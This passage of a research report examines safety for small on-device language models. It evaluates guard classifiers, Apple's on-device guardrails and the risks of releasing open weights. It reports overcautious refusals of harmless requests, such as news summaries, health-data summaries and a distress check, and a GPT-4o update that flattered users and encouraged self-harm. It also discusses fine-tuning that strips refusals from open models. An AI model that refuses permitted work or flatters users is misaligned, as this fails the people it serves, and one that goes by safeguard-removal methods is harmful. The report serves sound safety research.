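prompts of each kind. About 18% of the answers changed in two of Kaya's 4-bit models. At that level, detecting a shift of 5 points takes about 560 prompts, and detecting one of 3 points takes about 1,560. Many of the tests above used 100 to 500 prompts, which is too few to rule out a small loss.

Trained-in safety would have survived if the final version, after any repair, scored within 3 points of the original on harmful requests and within 3 points of its uncompressed counterpart on product rules, in every grammatical form and without refusing more harmless requests. A maker of locked devices could then treat it as the main safeguard for conversation. If the repair worked only on prompts phrased like the examples used for the repair, the maker would need a separate classifier, regardless of the model's scores before compression.

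## Whether on-device classifiers work in ordinary use

A maker that relies on a separate classifier needs to know how many forbidden requests the classifier catches when people phrase them in new ways, and how many harmless requests it blocks, but published scores can be misleading about both.

### Prompts the guards had not seen

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, written for the study. Accuracy is the share of prompts that a guard labels correctly, by flagging a harmful one or passing a harmless one. Seven of the guards scored as follows:

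| Guard | Public prompts (%) | New prompts (%) | Drop (points) | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 24 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 20 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 16 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 4 |
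| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 3 |

The last column estimates how far each score would have fallen if the guard had caught the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Scores can fall even then because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything does fairly well on the first set and badly on the second. This difference in the mix of prompts explains nearly all of the larger Llama Guard's drop and most of Granite's. It explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's, which caught roughly nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about three in ten of the new ones.

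One possible reason is contamination, meaning that a guard's training data included the public test prompts or close copies of them. The guard can then recognize a prompt without being able to judge it. If it has memorized a share c of the test and labels the rest correctly with probability a, its measured accuracy is

c + (1 − c) × a

A guard that classifies 60% of unfamiliar prompts correctly but has memorized three quarters of the test would score 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90%. Contamination would also distort rankings, because the guard trained on the most test prompts could come first.

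Young acknowledges that the results don't prove contamination. The new prompts were also harder, since they contain few openly harmful words, and the margin of error on a set of 145 prompts is about 8 points. A cleaner test would use new prompts written in the same plain style as the public ones, so that greater difficulty could not explain a drop.

In two families, the smaller guard was more accurate overall than the larger one. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion, while ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion and 54.7% with 9 billion. These results are less encouraging for phones than they look, because 65% of the test prompts were harmful, which favors a guard that flags more prompts. The small Llama Guard flagged 58% of harmful prompts and 36% of harmless ones, while the large one flagged 22% and 3%. The two were about equally good at telling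 harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the small one mostly just flagged more of both.

The small ShieldGemma separated the two kinds better than the larger ShieldGemma. But its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template Young put around the prompt, a wider gap than the one between the two ShieldGemma models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across the same templates.

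Two of the guards wrote an ordinary reply instead of a verdict in some cases: Nvidia's did so in 13.6% and the 5-billion-parameter Granite in 11.1%. A device maker can prevent this by restricting the guard's output to its verdict labels.

### Guards in other languages

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested guards in 13 language settings, including Arabic, Japanese and Turkish. They took rules from national AI laws and guidelines and had language models write prompts directly in each language, instead of translating English ones. Each rule led to plain prompts and to reworded ones with more local context, and both kinds included harmless prompts on the same subjects. The guards with fewer than 3 billion parameters gave these results (in percent):

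| Guard | Catches plain harmful prompts | Flags plain harmless prompts | Catches reworded harmful prompts | Flags reworded harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| DuoGuard, 1.5 billion | 35 | 19 | 21 | 10 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 48 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| BabelGuard, 1.5 billion | 83 | 13 | 57 | 5 |

The small Llama Guard flagged harmful and harmless prompts equally often, so its flags did not help tell them apart. Its modest drop in Young's test is therefore little evidence in its favor, because its performance had little room to fall.

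Contamination from memorized test prompts can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall from 48% to 5%, because both sets of prompts were new. Harder wording alone can evidently cause a drop as large as the one Young found. The larger, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did no better, catching 44% of the plain prompts and 4% of the reworded ones.

Zhao and colleagues' own model, BabelGuard, did much better, but they trained it on data from the same process that produced the test. The older guards were also at a disadvantage because some of the rules, such as duties on companies that develop AI, fall outside the kinds of harm they were trained to detect. The oven maker has the same problem with a generic guard.

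False alarms may be the bigger problem outside English. The 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts in English tests, but an average of 23.9% in other languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. The rate is worst in Indian and Southeast Asian languages. An early version was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not harmless ones, and it learned to associate any non-Latin script with harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Astroware then added harmless translations in all 46 languages to fix this, and the 23.9% rate was measured after that change.

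Other results suggest that the gap can be much smaller. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that guards trained separately for each of ten Indian languages judged users' messages correctly 84% to 85% of the time, compared with 86% in English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) measured how often guards that supervise AI agents change their verdict when the language changes. For six guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the rate was higher than in a control condition by an average of 0.8 percentage points in French, 2.5 in Turkish and 3.2 in Amharic. Two guards with 4 billion parameters leaned toward blocking in Swahili and Amharic.

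*Exstill* (2026), a company paper, covers six widely spoken languages. In one comparison, the company's own guard wrongly flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while three better-known guards flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. These differences are large enough that a maker selling in several countries should measure false alarms separately in each language. Training a guard on the languages it will be used in seems to work better than relying on English training to carry over.

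### When almost every request is harmless

Young's test has more harmful prompts than harmless ones. In a kitchen or on a phone, nearly every request is harmless, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose that people send a million prompts to a guard, and 1,000 of them are harmful. The guard has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would be a good result in any of the tests above. It catches 900 harmful prompts and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, which is 19,980. The share of its alarms that are right is

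900 ÷ (900 + 19,980) = 4.3%

The guard wrongly blocks about 22 prompts for every harmful one it catches. In general, if h is the share of prompts that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

r × h ÷ (r × h + f × (1 − h))

When very few inputs are harmful, a classifier's false alarms will outnumber its correct ones unless its false positive rate is very low.

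A developer can lower that rate by raising the threshold, at the cost of recall. The table shows the trade for the same guard and the same million prompts. It assumes that the guard's underlying scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones:

| Threshold | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Alarms that are right (%) |
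|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 10 | 980 | 99,900 | 1 |
| Medium | 90 | 2 | 900 | 19,980 | 4 |
| High | 78 | 0.5 | 780 | 4,995 | 14 |
| Very high | 60 | 0.1 | 600 | 999 | 38 |

Raising the threshold from medium to very high misses a third of what the medium threshold catches, but removes 95% of the false alarms. If a family asks the oven 20 questions a day, a 2% false alarm rate wrongly blocks a question every two or three days, while a 0.1% rate blocks one about every seven weeks. The better threshold depends on the rule. "Discuss only cooking" can have a very high threshold, while the ban on medical advice may justify more false alarms.

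The calculation is also more favorable for product rules because people break them far more often. If one request in 50 is off-topic, about half of the alarms from the guard with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate are correct.

Real guards do not clearly get their rate of wrongly blocked prompts down to 2%. At HaloGuard's English rate of 4.3%, a guard would wrongly block about 43,000 of the million prompts, and at 23.9% it would block about 239,000. Everyday rates should be lower, because the harmless prompts in safety tests are often chosen to resemble harmful ones. But almost all of the harmless prompts in Young's test were ordinary conversation, and the most accurate guard still flagged 8.8% of them. The guard that flagged the fewest harmless prompts, 0.6%, caught only 4.5% of the harmful ones.

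A company with servers can tolerate many false alarms because it can send every flagged prompt to a larger model before blocking anything. Astroware recommends a version of this in which its 0.8-billion-parameter guard checks everything and its 4-billion-parameter guard reviews the uncertain cases. A phone might have room for both guards, but the oven has to act on the first guard's result.

### Apple's two layers

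Apple's framework uses guardrails in a product that millions of people carry, but Apple does not give error rates for them. The guardrails check both the model's input, including the developer's instructions, and its output, according to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). In the talk, an Apple safety engineer says a problem gets through only if every layer of protection misses it. Apple also gives its models safety training in many languages, adds guardrail models specific to each language, and has native speakers help refine its tests. It suggests that developers add keyword lists or train a classifier for risks specific to their apps.

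Developers can relax the guardrails only when the model is transforming text that the app already has, such as summarizing a news article. This permissive mode applies only to plain-text output, so the usual guardrails stay on when the app asks for structured output.

Developers have complained about false alarms since the first test versions in 2025. In the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reports that the guardrails blocked "What is the capital of France?" but allowed the same question about Gondor, a fictional country. Another developer, who was building a camping assistant, had more than half of the prompts blocked, including some about purifying water. When a third tested an app on a personal journal, the guardrails blocked an entry about a violent crime against a friend. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, a developer found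 that the phone would give the population of New York but not of Sweden. The question about France worked again in the next test version.

Some of the false alarms lasted longer. MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* calls the guardrails in iOS 26 heavy-handed and says they often block text that names Apple's own products. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes a snooker app that could not get structured output about the player Judd Trump on a test version of iOS 27, presumably because of his surname. The permissive mode solved the problem for plain text, but the app needed structured output to display its player cards.

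A false alarm can be a safety failure. The developer of *one sec*, an app that helps people spend less time on social media, wanted the model to detect when a user was in deep distress so that the app could show crisis resources. According to *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the guardrails often blocked this check, which left the app unable to determine when to show them. Apple replied that it was investigating.

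### When the classifier allows a request and the model refuses

Even when an app relaxes the guardrails, the model itself can still refuse a request. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app reports that the permissive mode stopped the guardrail errors, but that the model still often declined to summarize articles. An Apple engineer replied that software cannot always tell a plain-text refusal from an answer, and that an app can reliably catch refusals only when it asks for structured output. The permissive mode works only for plain text, so an app that uses it cannot reliably catch refusals.

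In February 2026, Apple released a new on-device model with iOS 26.4, along with guardrails meant to block harmless content less often, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026). Some developers then saw more refusals, this time from the model itself. One reports in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests. About 80% of the refused requests succeeded on a second try with slightly different settings, so these were probably borderline decisions. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a developer's app could no longer handle even the topic "MIT Innovation". An Apple representative apologized, asked for details, and suggested giving the model a clear role, such as newsroom expert.

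Around the release of iOS 26.5, another developer asked why requests that had worked weeks earlier now caused guardrail errors (*Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*). Ordinary users got refusals too. *Shortcuts & On-Device Apple Intelligence* (Boalch, 2026) describes the on-device model declining to help with some screenshots because of rules about harmful requests.

The clearest case of the classifier and the model giving different results involves a health app that used Apple's model to write short summaries of its users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data. The app worked on iOS 26, but on the second beta of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, even though the classifier passed them in permissive mode, according to the thread *Foundation Models*. The developer of a journaling app reported a similar problem on an app that still worked normally on iOS 26 devices.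 The fault was therefore probably in the new model's training, and these developers had no setting that could correct it.

It is unclear whether the finished iOS 27 fixed this. Apple's list of changes for that version includes a model that follows instructions more accurately, but no change to the guardrails. iOS 27 was released to the public on September 14, 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*. A later post reports that an app running on iOS 27 got frequent false alarms during harmless analysis of songs, and that identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed, but the app used Apple's server model.

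Forum posts like these show that such failures occur, but they don't show how often. Developers whose apps work have little reason to post, test versions are unfinished, and a figure like 30% describes only one app's requests. Apple has usually replied by apologizing or asking for a report with the exact prompt. It also asks for the user's language and region, because these influence the guardrails. The posts do show that an update can break a working app in either layer, so a developer who depends on Apple's model should rerun a set of ordinary requests after every update.

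### Whether two imperfect layers are enough

Supporters of layered safety can accept all of these failures. Their reply is that no single layer has to be good, because a harmful answer gets through only when every layer misses it. Suppose the model's own training misses a share m₁ of harmful requests and the guard misses a share m₂. Both miss

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If the model misses 20%, the guard misses 10% and their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only 2% get through. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 6 points and 8% get through, which is hardly better than the guard alone. The benefit of a second layer therefore depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

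The second layer can help a great deal on familiar prompts. In a test by Alfarra and colleagues, the guard stopped nearly all the unsafe replies that a 1-billion-parameter model gave on HarmBench. However, those prompts are public, and the test used a related guard to judge the results.

On harder prompts, guards tend to fail together. Young found 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong, compared with about 140 expected from their individual error rates if their mistakes were independent. Adding a second guard of the same kind will therefore probably help less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. Many guards are trained on the same public datasets, or on labels written by the same large model, so they can have the same gaps.

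Layers that work differently are more likely to make different mistakes. Majhi and colleagues' word-counting classifiers, for instance, did better than a language model on disguised prompts and worse on unfamiliar ones. For the same reason, adding an output check to an input check is better than adding a second input check. The extra layer still has to catch something the others miss, and the output check in Zhou and colleagues' system caught nothing new on HarmBench.

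False alarms accumulate as well. If either layer can block a request and their false alarms are unrelated, a harmless request fails with probability

f₁ + f₂ − f₁ × f₂

If two layers wrongly flag 2% and 3% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, blocking every request that either layer flags will wrongly block 4.9% of harmless requests. The health app had this problem because one layer passed its prompts but the other still refused them. A maker can instead block a request only when both layers flag it. Under the same assumption, this lowers the false positive rate to 0.06%, but layers that separately catch 80% and 90% of harmful requests would together catch only 72%. That trade-off makes sense for a rule like "discuss only cooking", but not for requests about drug doses.

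### Measurements from real devices

None of these tests measures how often a guard on a phone or in an appliance fails in ordinary use. That would require a random sample of real requests from people who have agreed to share them, including requests the guard allowed. People who speak the user's language would label each request without seeing the guard's decision. For a voice assistant, the sample should also include the recordings, since a misheard word changes the text the guard receives.

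The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure by running the guard on harmless requests. If it blocks none of n requests, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, so 3,000 requests without a false alarm would show a rate below 0.1%. Each language needs its own sample. Apple or another phone maker could also have each device count blocks, retries and abandoned requests and send only the totals. These would show whether an update had made things worse without revealing what anyone wrote.

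Recall is harder to measure because harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. A maker would have to add test prompts written after the guard's training ended, by people who had not seen its training data. These prompts should include the ordinary ways honest users break the product's rules. Recording the model's and the guard's verdicts separately for every prompt would let the maker estimate ρ, and from it how much the second layer adds.

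For a household product, a guard would be convincing if it kept its false positive rate below 0.1% in every language the product is sold in and, at the same threshold, caught most of the newly written prompts that the model alone got wrong. If it could reach that rate only by missing most of those prompts, it would add little to the model's own training, and the maker would do better to use the memory for a more capable assistant.

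## Whether small open-weight models should be restricted at release

The oven maker's system prompt, classifier and temperature cap apply only to the model in the oven. Someone who runs the same open-weight model on a laptop has none of these safeguards and can also train it to stop refusing requests. To limit what that person can do, either the developer has to act before publishing the weights or the authorities have to act against the person afterwards.

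### Openness, testing and rules for uses

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Small firms can build on a model they could never afford to train (the computing for Meta's Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million). Researchers can study the model's weights. Without them, Kaya could not have reversed a Llama model's rounding errors, and Klerings and colleagues could not have found the feature in Gemma that responds to commands. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that risk should be measured by how much a model adds to the risk from search engines and other existing tools. Those tools now include much larger open models, so supporters of openness expect a phone-sized model to add very little.

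Others want developers to test and harden a model before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* advises developers to evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, including what the model can do after someone fine-tunes away its protections. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, with the degree of openness based on context and demonstrated safety.

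Another approach is to leave weights unrestricted and regulate what people do with them. Kapoor and colleagues come close to this position on fake sexual images of real people. Many of the models that produce such images run on an iPhone, so preventing the models from spreading is generally not feasible. But hosting sites can remove versions made for this purpose, social networks can take down the images, and legislators can penalize the people who make and share them. For biological weapons, the equivalent might be checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

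These camps overlap. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson co-wrote both the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and the one by Casper and colleagues. Someone can value open weights, want developers to test models before release, and think the law should deal mostly with how models are used. The camps disagree mainly about how much a release adds to the danger and whether anything a developer does beforehand makes a lasting difference.

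### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm to expect if a model comes out, minus the harm to expect if it does not. For one kind of misuse, a simple version is

marginal risk = H × (n₁ × p₁ − n₀ × p₀)

where H is the harm from each success, n₀ is the number of people who would try without the model, and p₀ is the share of them who would succeed. With the model available, these become n₁ and p₁.

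A model can add a lot of risk without giving anyone a new ability. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some fraud and 2% succeed using existing tools. If a new model raises the success rate to 2.1%, it adds one success a year. If it leaves the rate at 2% but makes the fraud cheap enough that 2,000 people try, it adds 20.

Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis of a model's misuse risk into six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk, and the existing defenses; show what risk the model adds; assess how easily defenders could adapt; and state the assumptions. Of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked, only one covered all six steps. They also cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

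Large models have become much more capable since those two studies. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that the top models were within five points of the estimated level of human experts. This is worrying for large models, but it strengthens the argument about small ones, because a person who wants help with a virus and can download gpt-oss-120b has little reason to ask a 3-billion-parameter model.

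The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats the added risk as minimal when a model only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. It reserves the most intensive tests for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and no model small enough to run on a phone is close to that threshold.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a weakness in this argument, which is that small increases in risk compound. If each release raises the risk by 5%, each looks acceptable by itself, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was (1.05²⁰). Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, instead of with last month's models, would show the total increase.

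The comparison also assumes that the attacker could use the larger model instead. That is usually true, since people can rent powerful computers by the hour. It may be false for malware that carries its own model onto a victim's machine, or for someone who works offline to avoid leaving records, because these uses depend on the model being small.

### How soon strong abilities reach small hardware

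Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, can run models as capable as the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, and most of the models have between 7 and 33 billion parameters, too many for a phone. Epoch AI says the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests.

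One model in the data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, is small enough to illustrate this. Released in August 2025, it scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached that level in September 2024, a lag of 11 months. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, Hunyuan 4B scored 51.9%, against 74% for o1-mini. Its nearest match on that exam is Claude 2.1, from November 2023, so the lag was about 20 months.

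When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. If dangerous skills took 11 to 20 months to reach 4-billion-parameter models, they would arrive between April 2026 and January 2027. This projection is very rough because it is based on one small model and two exams. Small models also have less room to store facts, and answering exam questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Still, the projection is a good reason to test phone-sized models now instead of assuming they are harmless.

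These scores don't show how much a model with under 4 billion parameters can help an attacker. The evidence on risky fields comes mainly from models far too large for a phone. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity & Tech* describes an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, another large Chinese model, was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws.

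### Attackers with cheap open models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* of "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The warning concerns software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

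Martin does not say how large these models are. "Cheap" could mean a model that runs on a laptop, or a very large one that costs little to rent. Larger models seem more likely, because agents that work through a long attack need to plan and use tools reliably, which phone-sized models do poorly. Martin also mentions resellers, which means that some attackers are using closed models through illegal access, and restricting open weights would not stop them.

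The warning supports arguments both for and against restriction. According to the NCSC, the attacks exploit no new kinds of weakness and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, which supports the claim that marginal risk is low. But the tools are fast, persistent and cheap to run at scale, so n in the formula above rises even if p does not, which is enough to increase harm. The agency's advice favors defense over restriction, since ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

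### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its servers. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues were writing. Even if Hugging Face deleted its copy, those already downloaded would keep working.

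A model small enough to run on a phone is even harder to withdraw. A compressed 3-billion-parameter model fits on a memory card, so people can share it without a hosting site.

Modified versions spread in the same way. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This figure covers models of all sizes, and neither it nor the download count shows how many people use a model or for what. Many people who remove refusals may be tired of models refusing harmless requests. The counts do show that anyone who can find a modified copy can avoid an open model's refusals without doing any training.

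### Licenses, staged release and tests

Because a release is permanent, everything a developer can do has to happen before it or travel with the weights.

The easiest measure is a license that forbids certain uses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such terms are hard to enforce and malicious users can ignore them. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved users in early 2023, but copies soon circulated freely. A license has more effect on a company that can be found and has a reputation to protect. An oven maker, for example, will probably obey a clause that requires a safety test before sale, because the developer could sue. Casper and colleagues describe methods that use only the weights to infer whether one model was derived from another. These would help a developer prove that a product contains its model.

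Staged release means widening access gradually. A developer might first let selected testers use the model on its servers, then open that service to everyone, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. This can reveal unexpected uses while the developer can still change its plans. Publishing the weights is still irreversible, though, and people who intend to misuse them have a strong reason to wait for their release.

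Casper and colleagues also consider forms of release between open and closed, which are poorly suited to small devices. A developer can keep some of a model's layers on its own server, but then the device needs a network connection for every token, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden layers if there are few of them. The developer can also encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters. Tying a model to particular secure chips is more practical for a company that makes both the model and the chips, and is similar to what makers of locked appliances already do, but the model is then no longer open-weight.

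Published safety tests are more informative, provided they cover the model an attacker would use. To test that model, a developer has to fine-tune its own model on harmful material and measure what the result can do. Among leading open-weight models, Casper and colleagues know of only gpt-oss for which the developer reported such tests before release. Cost is a poor reason to skip them, especially for small models. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and the expense would be similarly low for a developer. Testing doesn't make the weights safer, but the results can lead a developer not to publish them and can warn device makers.

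A developer can also publish a guard alongside the model, which saves an honest device maker the work of training a classifier. But anyone else can easily disable a separate guard, as Casper and colleagues note.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Filtering the training data is more ambitious. If a model never learns how to make a pathogen more contagious, removing its refusals will not reveal that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered versions of it.

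The filter worked in up to two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. The software flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms.
2. A small classifier examined the flagged documents and passed the harmless ones.

The strictest version discarded every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Another version used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5%. The classifier increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

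O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that cover harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they removed questions that models could answer correctly without reading the question. They also ran a version in which the model could not see the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on separate tests of general knowledge and common sense did not fall.

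The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in 10,000 steps that took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, while outside testers had typically undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. So an oven maker who fine-tuned a filtered model on recipes would probably not undo the filtering by accident, although fine-tuning can accidentally undo refusals.

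Filtered models still answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage. They note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which limits how much the model helps. Training models on false information about biological threats often raised their scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

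Whether 10,000 training steps is enough protection depends on whether an attacker has good training text, because someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting this text is the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. They also caution that their models are weaker than commercial ones of the same size and were not trained as chatbots.

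### Filtering in smaller models

Two experiments from 2026 used models small enough for a phone, with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual medical words and phrases, which did less damage to related subjects such as biology than deleting whole documents. Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and it scored around chance on two medical exams.

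Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents that the filter had removed, which made those texts less probable. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model (in millions):

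| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the knowledge after training | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the 1-billion-parameter model about 20 times harder to retrain than filtering documents alone, with only a small loss of general ability. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because retraining the model took only 2.09 million tokens, about the length of 20 novels. After filtering alone, it took about a hundred thousand tokens, or one novel.

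These numbers seem to contradict the 300 million tokens that *Deep Ignorance* reports, but the two studies measured different things. Predicting medical papers well requires learning their style and vocabulary, which a model can do quickly, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specific questions. In the *DETER* experiments, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after much longer fine-tuning. The two studies' models also differed in size, subject and amount of training. A fair comparison would run both tests on one commercial-quality model of 3 billion parameters. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether filtering would delay a determined attacker by weeks or minutes.

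Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation of gpt-oss in which one form of filtering also failed at larger scale, and conclude that results depend on the details. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works best for entire fields of science or engineering, and poorly for narrow topics within a field.

### Ignorance and obedience

Filtering training data can limit a model's knowledge, but the oven maker's rules concern how the model uses that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which need no special knowledge. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on data that included it.

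A rule such as "discuss only cooking" illustrates this difference. To enforce it by filtering training data, a developer would have to remove all text about football, politics, car repair and everything else that isn't cooking. The developer also trains the model before the oven exists, and other customers may want to build a football app with it. Filtering is even less suitable for enforcing the 230 °C limit, because no set of documents contains the knowledge that would let a model break it.

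Filtering looks more promising for the ban on medical advice, since medicine is a whole field, but a model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent, false answers to health questions, including one that said dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. If a parent asked the oven about ibuprofen, a filtered model that failed to refuse could invent a dose, which is worse than repeating the correct one. If the parent read out the leaflet first, the model could use the information in it despite the filtering.

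However, filtering can make refusal easier to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions, the model trained on data with medical words removed declined them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and declined questions on other subjects no more often. They suggest that the filtered model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar. The same shortcut makes exceptions difficult, since filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. An oven assistant that has to answer questions about food allergies but not painkillers would probably need a model that has learned about both.

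### Findings that would change minds

The most useful experiment would compare what people can do with and without a small model. Volunteers with no special training would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. One group would have only a search engine. A second would also have the best model under 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to remove its refusals and improve its skills. A third would have a search engine and a large open model.

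Supporters of open release should reconsider if a small model clearly helps attackers in a situation where a large one can't be used instead, such as an attack that has to run offline on a victim's device. A small model that only helps attackers more than a search engine does would concern them less while larger open models remain available. That finding should concern them more if developers stop releasing large models, because the best small models would then be the most capable ones attackers could get.

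If several generations of fine-tuned small models instead gave volunteers no advantage over a search engine, supporters of testing would have little reason to test every phone-sized release, and developers could test only models above some level of ability. The case for hardening depends on different evidence. Filtering would not be worth even the modest effort it takes if attackers could restore the filtered knowledge in a commercial-quality model with a few novels' worth of text.

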